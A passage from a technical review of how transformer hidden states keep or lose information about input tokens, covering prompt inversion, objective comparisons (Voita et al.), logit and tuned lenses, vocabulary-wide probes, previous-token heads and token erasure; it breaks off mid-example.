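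Recovery also depends on the kind of text. The best inverter reproduced 60.5% of the prompts in a programming set but only 13.0% of those in a set of dialogues by the AI company Anthropic. It was trained on neither set. Training required two million prompts, and storing 16 steps for each took over 500 gigabytes.

### Recoverable information and the prediction

Successful reconstruction shows that information about the text is present, but the model may not use all of it. Bell investigated this by looking for the directions in a middle-layer state to which the prediction is most sensitive. For each of n texts, he computed the gradient g of the prediction loss with respect to the last position's state, then formed the matrix

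Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

This approximates the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly small changes in the state affect the predicted probabilities. The most sensitive directions are the matrix's 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

Bell then either removed these 128 directions from the state or kept only them, and ran the remaining layers as usual. The table gives the median change in the output, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and values of several nats mean the original prediction is largely lost.

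| Model | State dimensions | Texts used to find directions | Remove the 128 directions | Keep only the 128 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2,000 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 2,000 | 7.01 | 4.26 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 2,000 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 200 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 0.201 | 10.54 |

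In the newer models, removing the most sensitive directions barely changes the output, while keeping only those directions destroys it. In GPT-2, both changes severely damage the output, and removal damages it more.

Sensitivity describes the effect of small changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole component, which is a large change. Bell treats the result for newer models as an empirical finding that the small-change approximation does not explain. His experiment swapping components between prompts in Mistral-7B supports the finding. When he replaced the sensitive component of one prompt's state with that of another prompt, the most probable next token stayed the same in 24 of 25 pairs. When he replaced everything else instead, the output moved close to the other prompt's prediction.

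The 128 sensitive directions, however, preserve about as much of the distance between prompts as 128 random directions would. Within them, the distance from one prompt's state to the nearest state of another prompt is roughly √(128/d) of the full distance, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 18% when d is 4,096. The remaining directions preserve over 90% of the full distance.

The sensitive component therefore differs from prompt to prompt, but the newer models' next prediction hardly depends on it. Its information is present but unused, at least for that one output, since Bell did not measure whether the models use it at later positions. The rest of the state accounts for most of the distance between prompts and also contains the content that drives the prediction, so the experiment does not reveal a separate store of input text that the model leaves unused.

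The evidence is weakest for the largest models. Bell used only 200 texts to find the directions in Mistral-7B and the two 14-billion-parameter models. When he repeated the procedure on two separate halves of a larger sample, the directions from one half accounted for only 5–7% of the squared gradients in the other, compared with about 3% for 128 random directions. Removing the supposedly sensitive directions was therefore not very different from removing arbitrary ones. He used 2,000 texts for each of the smaller models, but TinyLlama and Phi-2 have at least that many dimensions.

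Sampling error alone probably does not explain why GPT-2 behaves differently, because GPT-2 XL and TinyLlama had equal sample sizes and fairly similar numbers of dimensions. The number of directions also matters. With 32 directions instead of 128, removing them from GPT-2 Small raised the loss by 2.28 nats, and keeping only them raised it by 5.18. Removal was therefore the less harmful of the two, as in the newer models, but it was still far more harmful than in any of them.

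Bell also tried to hide the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the state. An attacker compared the noisy state with the stored states of up to 50,000 candidate prompts. Across 1,536 combinations of model, layer, noise shape and noise level, none kept the model's top prediction unchanged at least half the time while also limiting the attacker's success rate to half. In Mistral-7B, noise confined to 128 carefully chosen directions reduced the success of a simple nearest-neighbour search to 7%, compared with 93–95% for other noise that did similar damage to the output. But an attacker who knew which directions were noisy and discounted them found the right prompt every time, because the other directions were enough to identify it.

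The inverter for full sequences also worked despite equal noise in every coordinate, getting 95.3% of the tokens right and reconstructing 22.6% of the passages exactly. Noise scaled up in the less sensitive coordinates reduced these figures to 1.1% and zero. Bell gives both kinds of noise the same nominal level, σ = 5, but in the scaled version the standard deviation in each coordinate is σ divided by the square root of its sensitivity. The two tests therefore use different amounts of noise.

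A model's design can force it to keep predictive content separate from the rest of its state. Bell trained small transformers whose output layer reads only 64 or 128 of the state's 768 dimensions, leaving the others as memory. Noise could then hide the prompt while preserving more of the prediction than in any ordinary model he tested. However, these models had a higher prediction loss, between 5.80 and 6.08 nats per token, compared with 4.23 for a standard model of the same size.

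## One architecture trained on three objectives

A model's training objective could affect how long its hidden states keep information about the input token, because it determines what the last layer has to produce. Voita and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training the same six-layer transformer architecture separately on three tasks. One model predicted the next token, one restored masked tokens, and one translated English into German or French. Published models such as GPT-2 and BERT are harder to compare because they also differ in size, training data and vocabulary.

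All three models had 512-dimensional states, eight attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. They started from the same initial parameters and were trained on the same English sentences, taken from translation datasets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs. The findings held for both language pairs, every dataset size and several random initialisations.

In the translation model, Voita and colleagues studied only the encoder, which reads the English sentence. A separate decoder attends to the encoder's final states as it produces the translation, so no prediction has to come from a single encoder state. For the masked model, they selected 15% of the tokens in each sentence. They replaced 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random token, left 10% unchanged, and trained the model to output the original token in all three cases.

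### The information bottleneck

Their hypothesis came from the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek published in 1999. For an input X and an output Y, the method looks for a representation Z that maximises

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X)

where β is a positive number that sets the cost of keeping information about the input. Suppose X is one of two nouns or two verbs, all equally likely, and Y depends only on whether X is a noun or a verb. A representation that identifies the word holds two bits about X, while one that records only the word class holds one. Both are equally informative about Y, so the method prefers the second. A different Y would make different information worth keeping.

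In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that the successive layers of a neural network move towards this optimum. Voita and colleagues therefore expected the next-token model to lose information about the current token as it built up information about the next one. In their online summary, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, they go further and say the model is "forced to forget" the current token. The training loss has no β term, so the pressure to forget is weaker than that. The model computes about 32,000 output scores from only 512 coordinates, so almost any component of the final state changes some of the scores. A large leftover component for the current token could distort the prediction, but a small one would do little harm.

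### What the clustered estimate measures

Mutual information is difficult to estimate for vectors with 512 coordinates, so Voita and colleagues replaced each state with a cluster label. At each layer, they collected the states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They sorted these states into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They then computed the mutual information between tokens and labels from the number of times each token fell into each cluster.

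Clustering the hidden states can give a very different result from the exact mutual information. Suppose tokens A and B occur 100 times each and all 200 hidden states are different. Each state belongs to only one token, so the exact mutual information is one bit, wherever the states lie. If the states are grouped into two clusters, the estimate depends on how they are arranged.

| Arrangement | A in cluster 1 | A in cluster 2 | B in cluster 1 | B in cluster 2 | Clustered information |
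|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens far apart | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 bit |
| Partly mixed | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.28 bits |
| Fully mixed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 bits |

Clusters can mix tokens fully even when a linear probe identifies the token perfectly. In the earlier toy example, A has states (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and B has states (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Two clusters would separate these by their large first coordinate, so each would contain half of A's states and half of B's. With four clusters, each would contain only one token, and the estimate would rise to one bit. The estimate therefore reflects whether the token dominates the distances between states, at a resolution set by the number of clusters.

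Earlier work on the information bottleneck had the same problem. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's output into bins and reported that information about the input fell during training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that in networks of this kind, with strictly increasing activation functions, the true amount of information almost never depends on the weights. For a finite set of inputs, this amount equals the entropy of the input, which was 12 bits for the 4,096 inputs in the original experiment. Smaller bins brought the estimate close to this constant. The original estimates fell because the states clustered more tightly, mostly with others of the same class. Clustering does lose information if the network adds noise to its states, because noise makes nearby states hard to distinguish.

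Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, provide a similar example from a language model. They estimated information about the next token from similarities between states in a GPT-2 Small model fine-tuned on number sequences. The estimate fell from 0.27 at layer 10 to 0.02 at layer 12, while the accuracy of predictions read from those layers rose from 55% to 72%. They interpret the fall as a shift towards memorisation, and accuracy on sequences unlike the training data dropped from 57% to 50%. But layer 12 can hardly have lost more than nine-tenths of the information about the next token, because predictions read from it were more accurate overall.

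### What each model kept

In the next-token model of Voita and colleagues, the clustered information about the current token fell steadily from the first layer to the last. If this model is injective, like the causal models in the collision tests, its exact information about the token did not fall. The translation encoder lost much less clustered information, perhaps because its decoder needed the exact English word. In the masked model, which received intact sentences for this test, the clustered information fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these stages context encoding and token reconstruction.

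In a second test on the masked model, a random token replaced the original at some positions. At those positions, information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the original rose. The upper layers therefore build an estimate of the token that belongs at the position. In ordinary text, this is also the input token, so the model looks as if it is recovering information about its input. Training also gives the model a reason to use visible tokens, since about half of those at the selected positions are correct. This is because random replacement and no replacement are equally common.

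Voita and colleagues checked the token results with a nearest-neighbour search that included easily confused words. They chose random words from the 5,000 most common. For each, they collected 1,000 occurrences and added 9,000 occurrences of the ten tokens closest to it in the model's embedding space, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They measured what share of the states nearest to each occurrence belonged to the same word. Random neighbours would match about 10% of the time. The results for all three models closely resembled the clustered estimates, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of k-means. However, the search also relies on distances, so it is not independent evidence that the token became unrecoverable.

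To test how well the states preserve position, they took many occurrences of the same word, found the five occurrences with the closest states to each, and measured how much their positions in their sentences differed. These differences grew with depth, and more so in the next-token and masked models than in the translation encoder. In the encoder's last layer, the states for "it" were still visibly ordered by position in a two-dimensional plot. Word order in the source sentence is useful to a translation decoder, whereas neither of the other models has to output a position.

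They also measured how often the nearest states had the same neighbouring token. In the next-token model, the share with the same left neighbour fell with depth, while the share with the same right neighbour rose. The model cannot see the right neighbour, so this rise reflects its predictions. In the masked model, the neighbours became more important up to the second layer and then less important.

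A test with grammatical tags gave a similar result. These tags describe the phrases a word combines with on each side. A transitive verb, for example, takes a subject on its left and an object on its right. States in the next-token model first became more organised by the left part of the tag, then less so as the right part became more important.

A neighbouring word can have less effect on the distances between representations and still be easy to decode from them. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) trained probes to recover information about surrounding words from BERT, ELMo and GPT, and the probes often did so almost perfectly.

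The loss may also depend on how common a token is. Voita and colleagues measured change between layers with a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. It gives a perfect similarity score when one set is a linear transformation of the other. By this measure, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones in the translation and next-token models, although the difference disappeared in the top layers of the next-token model. In the masked model, rare tokens changed more during reconstruction. The clustered estimate covers only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, so it may overstate the loss for the rest of the vocabulary.

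### How a token can return to a position

In a causal model, with the earlier tokens fixed, exact information about the current token cannot increase from one layer to the next. In a masked model, this limit applies to all positions together but not to each one separately. Suppose the state at position 1 contains one bit about its input token. The first layer moves this bit to position 2, and the second layer moves it back. The information at position 1 falls from one bit to zero and then returns to one, while the two positions together hold one bit throughout.

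A token can be inferred from other positions even if none of them has stored a copy of it. In "once upon a time", the other three words make "upon" easy to guess. The masked model learns to guess this way because training hides most of the selected tokens.

Voita and colleagues conclude from the recovery that the extra information came from other positions. The random-replacement test supports this, because the original token had been removed from the input, so the model could infer it only from the surrounding tokens. The conclusion is less certain for intact sentences. The token's information could have stayed at its own position as a small component in the middle layers and become larger near the top. In that case, the clustered estimate would fall and then rise without any transfer between positions. Voita and colleagues also state that such a recovery is impossible for a whole layer,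 which is true of exact information but not of the clustered estimate.

### How much the objective explains

Voita and colleagues conclude that the objective determines what information a model loses. The models had the same architecture, English text and initial parameters, so these can't explain the differences between them. Models trained on different tasks also differed much more in the CCA comparison than models trained on the same task from different initial parameters.

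The three tasks differ in more than the output they require. The next-token model can attend only to earlier tokens, while the other two can attend to the whole sentence. The masked model was trained on corrupted text for a million steps, whereas the others were trained until they converged. The translation encoder was trained together with a decoder, on German or French text as well as English. The states of the translation and masked models were more similar to each other than to those of the next-token model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this could come either from access to the full sentence or from having to focus on the current token, but the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

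They did isolate one of these differences. To measure a token's influence, they prevented other positions from attending to it in one layer and recorded how much the states at those positions changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. This extreme influence disappeared when they retrained the translation and next-token models with 10% of input tokens replaced at random, without changing what the models had to predict.

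The experiment also does not show what happens in deeper models, in longer texts or in words split into several tokens. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that token identity in large causal models was hardest to decode around mid-depth and partly recovered later, so next-token models do not always lose this information steadily.

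The strongest later evidence that the prediction target matters comes from speech models. In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) compared the layers of 11 models with the audio features that enter the transformer. In models trained to recover those features from masked audio, the middle layers became less similar to the input and the final layers more similar again. This final increase was weaker in models trained to predict categories derived from an intermediate layer. In a randomly initialised model, similarity to the input changed little with depth, so the architecture alone did not produce the pattern. The final layers of FaST-VGS also became more similar to the input, although the model was not trained to recover it. Pasad and colleagues could not explain this, but FaST-VGS may have inherited the pattern from wav2vec 2.0,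 whose weights it started from.

In text models, the effects of earlier training can also persist after the objective changes. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, studied diffusion language models, which learn to restore a whole corrupted sequence. LLaDA was trained this way from the start, and its state changed very little through the first 13 layers, where the cosine similarity between consecutive layers was above 0.95. The next-token model Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. Dream-7B began as Qwen2.5 and was then trained on the diffusion objective, but its pattern of similarity across layers stayed close to Qwen2.5's. These similarities measure how much each layer changes the state, so they don't show whether the state still identifies the token.

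In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) also attribute differences between layers mainly to the training objective. They measured how widely the states within a prompt spread across different directions. The spread fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, a next-token model, but stayed high in BERT. An image model that predicted patches in sequence showed the same dip as Pythia, but four image models with other objectives did not. Mamba complicates this explanation because it also predicts the next token, yet its spread changed much less across layers. Unlike Pythia, it has no attention layers. The models also differed in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the objective as well as the 2019 experiment did.

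A controlled study of BERT found smaller effects, though it tested grammar and sentence properties instead of token identity. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained the same architecture on the same text with five objectives. In one, the model summed the character codes of a masked token and predicted the remainder after division by five. Probes identified the tense of the main verb with 88.7% accuracy in this model, compared with 88.5% after ordinary masked-token training. Training on random labels had a larger effect, reducing accuracy at detecting swapped words from 86.5% to 68.9%. These figures come from the best layer for each task, so models with similar scores could still differ in where the information appears or disappears.

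*Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides models that would allow a larger repeat of the 2019 experiment. It pairs encoders with next-token decoders at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and includes versions that switched from one objective to the other partway through training.

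## Decoding the current token at each layer

A trained decoder can identify a token that clustering misses, because it learns which directions of the hidden state to use. In 2019, Brunner and colleagues ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through BERT-base and trained decoders to map the hidden states at each of its 12 layers back to the input vectors. They tested the decoders on held-out pairs, using the nearest-neighbour search described earlier.

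Comparing the states directly with the input vectors worked well up to about layer 4, after which accuracy fell roughly linearly. With a linear map and cosine similarity, the search still found the right vector for 93% of tokens at layer 12. A non-linear map with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons did about as well.

### Why 93% is less than it seems

The decoder only had to choose among the tokens of one sentence pair, about 58 on average. Suppose each wrong candidate's similarity score comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the right candidate's comes from the same distribution shifted up by 4. The chance that the right candidate scores highest then depends heavily on the number of candidates.

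| Candidates | Right candidate scores highest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% |
| 58 (an average sentence pair) | 94% |
| 30,522 (BERT's vocabulary) | 46% |
| about 262,000 (Gemma 3's vocabulary) | 28% |

The same state, read equally well, thus gives 94% in one test and 46% in the other. The real gap could be wider, because a vocabulary contains many more similar tokens, such as "is", "was" and "were", than a single sentence does.

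Position also affects the score. BERT's input vector is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding that marks the first or second sentence. No two candidates share a position, so a map that recovered only the position could find the correct vector every time without identifying any tokens. Brunner and colleagues respond by citing earlier work that found BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, whereas tokens stay identifiable. This makes a purely positional decoder unlikely, but even approximate position information would shorten the list of candidates.

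The decoder must have used position or segment information, because the two sentences in each pair are often near-copies. In one pair that Brunner and colleagues print, about three quarters of the tokens occur more than once. Two copies of "growth" have the same token embedding, so a decoder that recovered only the token would have to guess between them and would average about 60% accuracy on this pair. The 93% therefore measures how well the state preserves the token together with some information about where it occurred.

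Brunner and colleagues also applied the maps to other layers. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 identified 94% at that layer and even more at almost every earlier layer. The directions that identify a token at layer 12 must therefore already identify it near the input, which suggests that the layers do not move this information into new directions. The layer 1 map probably does worse at later layers because it was not trained to ignore what those layers add.

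### Decoding with the model's own output layer

A model's output layer is already a decoder that covers its whole vocabulary. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020), Kao, Wu and colleagues fed the states of every BERT layer into the output layer without further training, although pretraining had fitted it only to the last layer. In most of the BERT-type models they tested, the output layer returned the input token from the intermediate layers more than 80% of the time.

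The decoder reproduced the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" exactly from layers 8 and 9. From layer 12, which it was trained on, it returned "sad" in place of "bitter" and a full stop in place of "it". Pretraining scores BERT's output only at the 15% of positions selected for prediction, so it does not require the last layer to reproduce the visible tokens at other positions.

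Residual connections could explain why one decoder works at so many depths, since they carry the input forward. But Kao and colleagues point out that BERT-large has the same connections and normalisation, yet its decoding accuracy was much lower, especially in the early layers. Those layers may still encode the tokens, since nobody refitted the readout to them.

In a causal model the output layer predicts the next token, so using it on intermediate states tests two things at once. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a state h from any layer:

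logits = LayerNorm(h) · W_U

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens would return the input token if a state stayed close to that token's embedding. The lens almost never returned the input token. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the distribution decoded after the first layer was already closer in KL divergence to the model's final prediction than to the input. Nostalgebraist concluded that the model immediately converts its inputs into a very different representation instead of keeping them.

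An addendum to the post weakens this conclusion by showing that looking only at the top guess misses a good deal of information about the input. When nostalgebraist checked the input token's rank in each layer's distribution, it was often in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and a token at rank 500 is still in the top 1%. In a text that used the rare word "plasma" twice, the first occurrence kept a strikingly high rank through the layers, and the model later copied the word correctly.

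The GPT-2 pattern also does not hold for causal models in general. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top guess is often the input token in more than half of the layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), by contrast, reports that in a Qwen model the lens gave the actual next token an average probability of only about 0.003 at layer 36. That figure is a lower bound because it counts only the eight most probable tokens, but middle layers can clearly stop resembling the input without starting to resemble the output.

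Belrose and colleagues identify two reasons why the lens misreads states. First, it ignores everything the remaining layers would add, which amounts to assuming that their contribution is zero. If they add a similar vector to every state, the lens is off by that vector each time. Second, the directions in which states vary drift from layer to layer, so a matrix fitted to the last layer doesn't suit the earlier ones. Their tuned lens corrects for both by training a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

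tuned logits = LayerNorm(A h + b) · W_U

In Pythia 12B, a tuned lens map trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss. The loss was larger between layers whose states varied in less similar directions (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). The coordinates therefore change gradually across layers. But the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it doesn't measure how much information about the input token remains.

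### Probing against the whole vocabulary

Rizwan and colleagues used a probe of nearly the same form in June 2026 and trained it to identify the input token. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, which other developers had trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. For a state h at layer l, the probe computes

z = W h + b

and scores every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between z and that token's row in the model's input embedding matrix. The embedding matrix stays frozen. Training starts with W as the identity matrix, and a weak penalty keeps it from moving far without need.

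This design limits how much the probe can learn by itself. An ordinary linear classifier for Gemma 3 12B, which has 3,840-dimensional states and about 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary, would need about a billion weights, with a separate set for each token. The matrix W has fewer than 15 million, and all tokens share them. The probe therefore can't memorise a rule for one token, but it can recognise a token it never met in training if the shared map works for that token. This matters because the training set was typically capped at 150,000 tokens (3,000 sequences of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles), too few to cover Gemma's vocabulary.

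Accuracy was high in the early layers, fell to its lowest at 40–60% of the model's depth (about layers 19 to 29 of the 48 in Gemma 3 12B), partly recovered, and fell again near the output. The high early accuracy suggests that the probe's labels were the current tokens. The description of the training data mentions labels shifted by one place, as in next-token training, but a probe trained on shifted labels would do badly in the first layers.

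The final drop fits the account of Voita and colleagues, in which the last state only has to support the prediction. The minimum at mid-depth is harder to explain. It could come from the probe, which succeeds only if a single affine map can turn the states back into input embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B to tell which of 1,000 common word senses a word had in context. These probes use separate weights for each sense instead of the embedding matrix, but their accuracy also dipped at intermediate depth and then partly recovered, which makes the probe a less likely explanation.

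Li and Subramani (2025) made a larger comparison in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, training linear and non-linear probes on 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, across six languages. They found the early decline but did not emphasise a recovery. They report that word identity is prominent in early layers, then weakens and takes an increasingly non-linear form with depth, while inflection, such as tense or number, stays linearly decodable throughout.

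The growing advantage of non-linear probes suggests re-encoding. The contrast with inflection is less informative than it looks, because a probe for number chooses among two or three options, while a probe for word identity chooses among thousands. With the scores assumed in the table above, a probe that picks the right token from the full vocabulary only 28% of the time would still pick it over a single alternative 99.8% of the time, so information about inflection could fade as much as information about word identity with little drop in probe accuracy.

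### Why accuracy can recover in a causal model

When the earlier tokens are fixed, a causal model can't gain information about the current token from one layer to the next. If probe accuracy rises, there are therefore at least three other possible explanations.

The model may re-encode the token in a form that a linear probe can decode. In the earlier toy example, where the sign of the product xy encodes the token, an MLP can compute the token from x and y and write it to an unused coordinate. This adds no information to the state, because the MLP computes the new coordinate from the existing ones.

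Context may also help the probe guess the current token. For example, a later layer could attend to "New" and recover "York" after information about "York" has faded. The limit on information doesn't rule this out, because the earlier tokens vary across a probe's test set, and many tokens in Wikipedia text are predictable from context.

The third possibility is that the geometry of the middle layers makes the probe harder to train. Rizwan and colleagues measured how widely the states within a prompt spread across directions, using the same kind of entropy as Skean and colleagues. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of the total squared length along perpendicular directions, the entropy is

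H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

The entropy is 0.69 nats when two directions have equal shares and 0.06 when the shares are 99% and 1%. It fell towards the middle layers and rose again towards the output, and probe accuracy was low at the minimum and the start of the rise. When one or two directions account for most of the length, the differences between tokens are small by comparison. An affine map can subtract a shared component and magnify what remains, but W then has to move far from the identity matrix, which may not happen in a short training run.

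These explanations predict different results for tokens that are hard to predict from context. If the recovery comes from context, it should disappear on randomly shuffled text or for tokens that the model had given a low probability. If it comes from re-encoding, it should remain, and a non-linear probe should show a much shallower minimum. Rizwan and colleagues leave the non-linear analysis of the middle layers to future work. For now, re-encoding is the best supported of the three explanations because of Li and Subramani's result, although that result does not rule out the other two.

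### Shared words where tokens decode poorly

Low probe accuracy does not mean that a token has little effect on the state. Rizwan and colleagues tested how much wording influences the state, using triplets of an anchor sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor with similar words but a different meaning. The model fails a triplet if its vector for the anchor is closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase. They used 125,000 triplets built from 5,000 factual statements, and 4,752 image captions in which small changes alter the meaning.

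One anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake". Its distractor uses exactly the same words, but the child looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 add no position vector to the embeddings, so the two sentences have the same average input embedding and both models must fail this triplet before the first layer. To pass at a later layer, the states must represent which action applies to which object strongly enough to outweigh the shared words.

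Failures caused by shared wording were most frequent around mid-depth, where the probe was least accurate at identifying tokens. These results are compatible because the probe must pick one token out of a whole vocabulary, while the triplet test is a choice between two sentences, which a much weaker trace of the words can decide. The failures may also have peaked without any growth in the words' influence, since the signal for meaning was weak at that depth as well.

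An anchor shares grammatical structure as well as words with its distractor. For example, "Justin Fleming was originally from" and "Andrew Durante is originally from" have the same structure and the same pattern of names and verbs, which "Justin Fleming was native to" matches less closely. Some of the similarity could therefore come from sentence structure, which would be consistent with poor token decoding.

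A separate experiment suggests that wording affects a model's predictions as well as the similarity of its vectors. Rizwan and colleagues changed 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B by editing its weights, then asked about unrelated facts that should have stayed the same. The most probable next token changed for 56.6% of questions phrased like the edited statement and for 49.3% of those phrased differently. Most of the changes therefore occurred regardless of wording, but shared wording added about seven percentage points.

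## Decoding the preceding tokens from one position

In a model with rotary encoding, such as Llama, the state at each position starts out as only the embedding of the token there. In "Star Wars", the initial state at "Wars" does not depend on "Star", so any information about "Star" that a probe later finds there must have arrived through attention.

### How an earlier token reaches a later position

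A previous-token head is an attention head that gives most of its weight to the position one step back. It multiplies the state there by its value matrix W_V and its output matrix W_O, and the model adds the result to the current state. If such a head in the first layer attended only to the previous position, and nothing else changed the state, the result would be

h_t = e(x_t) + W_O W_V e(x_{t−1})

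where e(x) is the embedding of token x and normalisation is left out.

Suppose states have four coordinates and embeddings use only the first two, with "Star" at (3, 1, 0, 0) and "Wars" at (1, −2, 0, 0). If a head's W_O W_V copies the first two coordinates of "Star" into the last two at "Wars", the state at "Wars" becomes (1, −2, 3, 1). A linear probe can read "Wars" from the first pair and "Star" from the second. If the head wrote its copy into the first pair instead, the two embeddings would add up to (4, −1, 0, 0). The last position of "Wars Star" would have the same state, so no probe could tell from it which token came first.

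When the head spreads its attention, the copy mixes information from several tokens. With a weight of 0.6 on "Star" and 0.4 on "Wars" itself, the second pair becomes (2.2, −0.2). As long as the weights stay the same, a linear probe can still recover (3, 1) by subtracting 0.4 times the first pair and dividing by 0.6. If the remaining weight fell on a changing set of other tokens, the copy would be noisy.

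Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on synthetic lists of items and labels. The first head attended one step back and copied the preceding token into a separate subspace. The second head used the copy to find the label that had followed an earlier occurrence of the same item. This mechanism, called an induction head, lets a model continue "Star" with "Wars" if the phrase has already appeared. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes previous-token heads that influence induction heads in a circuit of GPT-2 Small.

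The synthetic model had only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so 64 dimensions were enough to give each token and position its own direction. Llama-2-7b has 32,000 tokens, and each of its heads can write to at most 128 of the state's 4,096 dimensions, so copies of different tokens must overlap.

Several heads may together copy the preceding position's state. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous position, but others in the same layer also attended there. Removing a single component of that layer's query matrix greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. The heads seemed to read from and write to largely different subspaces, which would let them copy more of the preceding state together than any one could alone. Bushnaq and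 colleagues call this evidence weak. The comparison is also only between heads, so it does not show that the copies stay separate from the current token.

Information about tokens further back can reach a position directly, through a head that attends that far back, or in several steps. For example, if the state at "Wars" already contains "Star", a later position that copies from "Wars" can receive both. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes the state after two such copying steps as the sum of four token embeddings and four position embeddings.

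### Separate probes for each layer and offset

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tested how well such traces can be decoded in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and offset, with offsets from −3 to −1 for preceding tokens, 0 for the current token and 1 for the next. Including the embeddings and the final output, there were 34 depths and 170 probes per model. Each probe scores every token in the vocabulary, 32,000 in Llama-2 and about 128,000 in Llama-3.

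The probes were trained on 428,000 tokens from The Pile. On 273,000 unseen Pile tokens, the probes for the current and previous tokens gradually lost accuracy through the layers of Llama-2-7b, while the next-token probes improved.

Some of a probe's accuracy for the previous token comes from guessing it from the current token alone. For example, "New" is a good guess for the token before "York". The probe on the embeddings measures how well such guessing works, because attention has not yet acted there. A causal model cannot copy from later tokens, so probes for those tokens can find only predictions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes for tokens at various distances ahead in three models. The probes' accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens it was no longer clearly better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

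### Rapid loss at the end of words and names

Feucht and colleagues then ran the probes on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept the prompts that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. They expected the state at a subject's last token to contain the preceding tokens as well, because earlier research had found that models gather facts about the subject there.

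Instead, Feucht and colleagues found that at the last token of a subject, probe accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. They call this token erasure, and their project page puts the loss at around layer 10. It did not occur at other tokens in the same prompts or at single-token subjects. For single-token subjects, probes identified the preceding token almost every time. This comparison may overstate the difference, though, because the token before a single-token subject was probably often a common word such as "of", while the token before the last one in a longer subject is part of a name.

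The same drop appeared at the end of named entities in Wikipedia, so the short CounterFact prompts did not cause it. It also appeared at the end of multi-token words such as "intermittent". To find these words, Feucht and colleagues split 500 Wikipedia articles at spaces, which gave 80,606 last tokens for Llama-2-7b. This method also counts a short word followed by a comma as a multi-token word whose last token is the comma.

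### The erasure score

If erasure marks the end of a word or name, it could reveal which groups of tokens a model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues define a score for this purpose. For the state at position t and offset i, let δ(t, i) be the fall in the probability that the probe assigns to the correct token between layer 1 and layer 9:

δ(t, i) = P₁(x_{t+i}) − P₉(x_{t+i})

For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

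ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum runs over every position t in the sequence and the offsets −1 and −2. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if the decoded token is inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. The score therefore rises when a token inside the sequence becomes less probable and falls when a token before the sequence does.

In the example "go to Calgary", Llama-2 splits the last word into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

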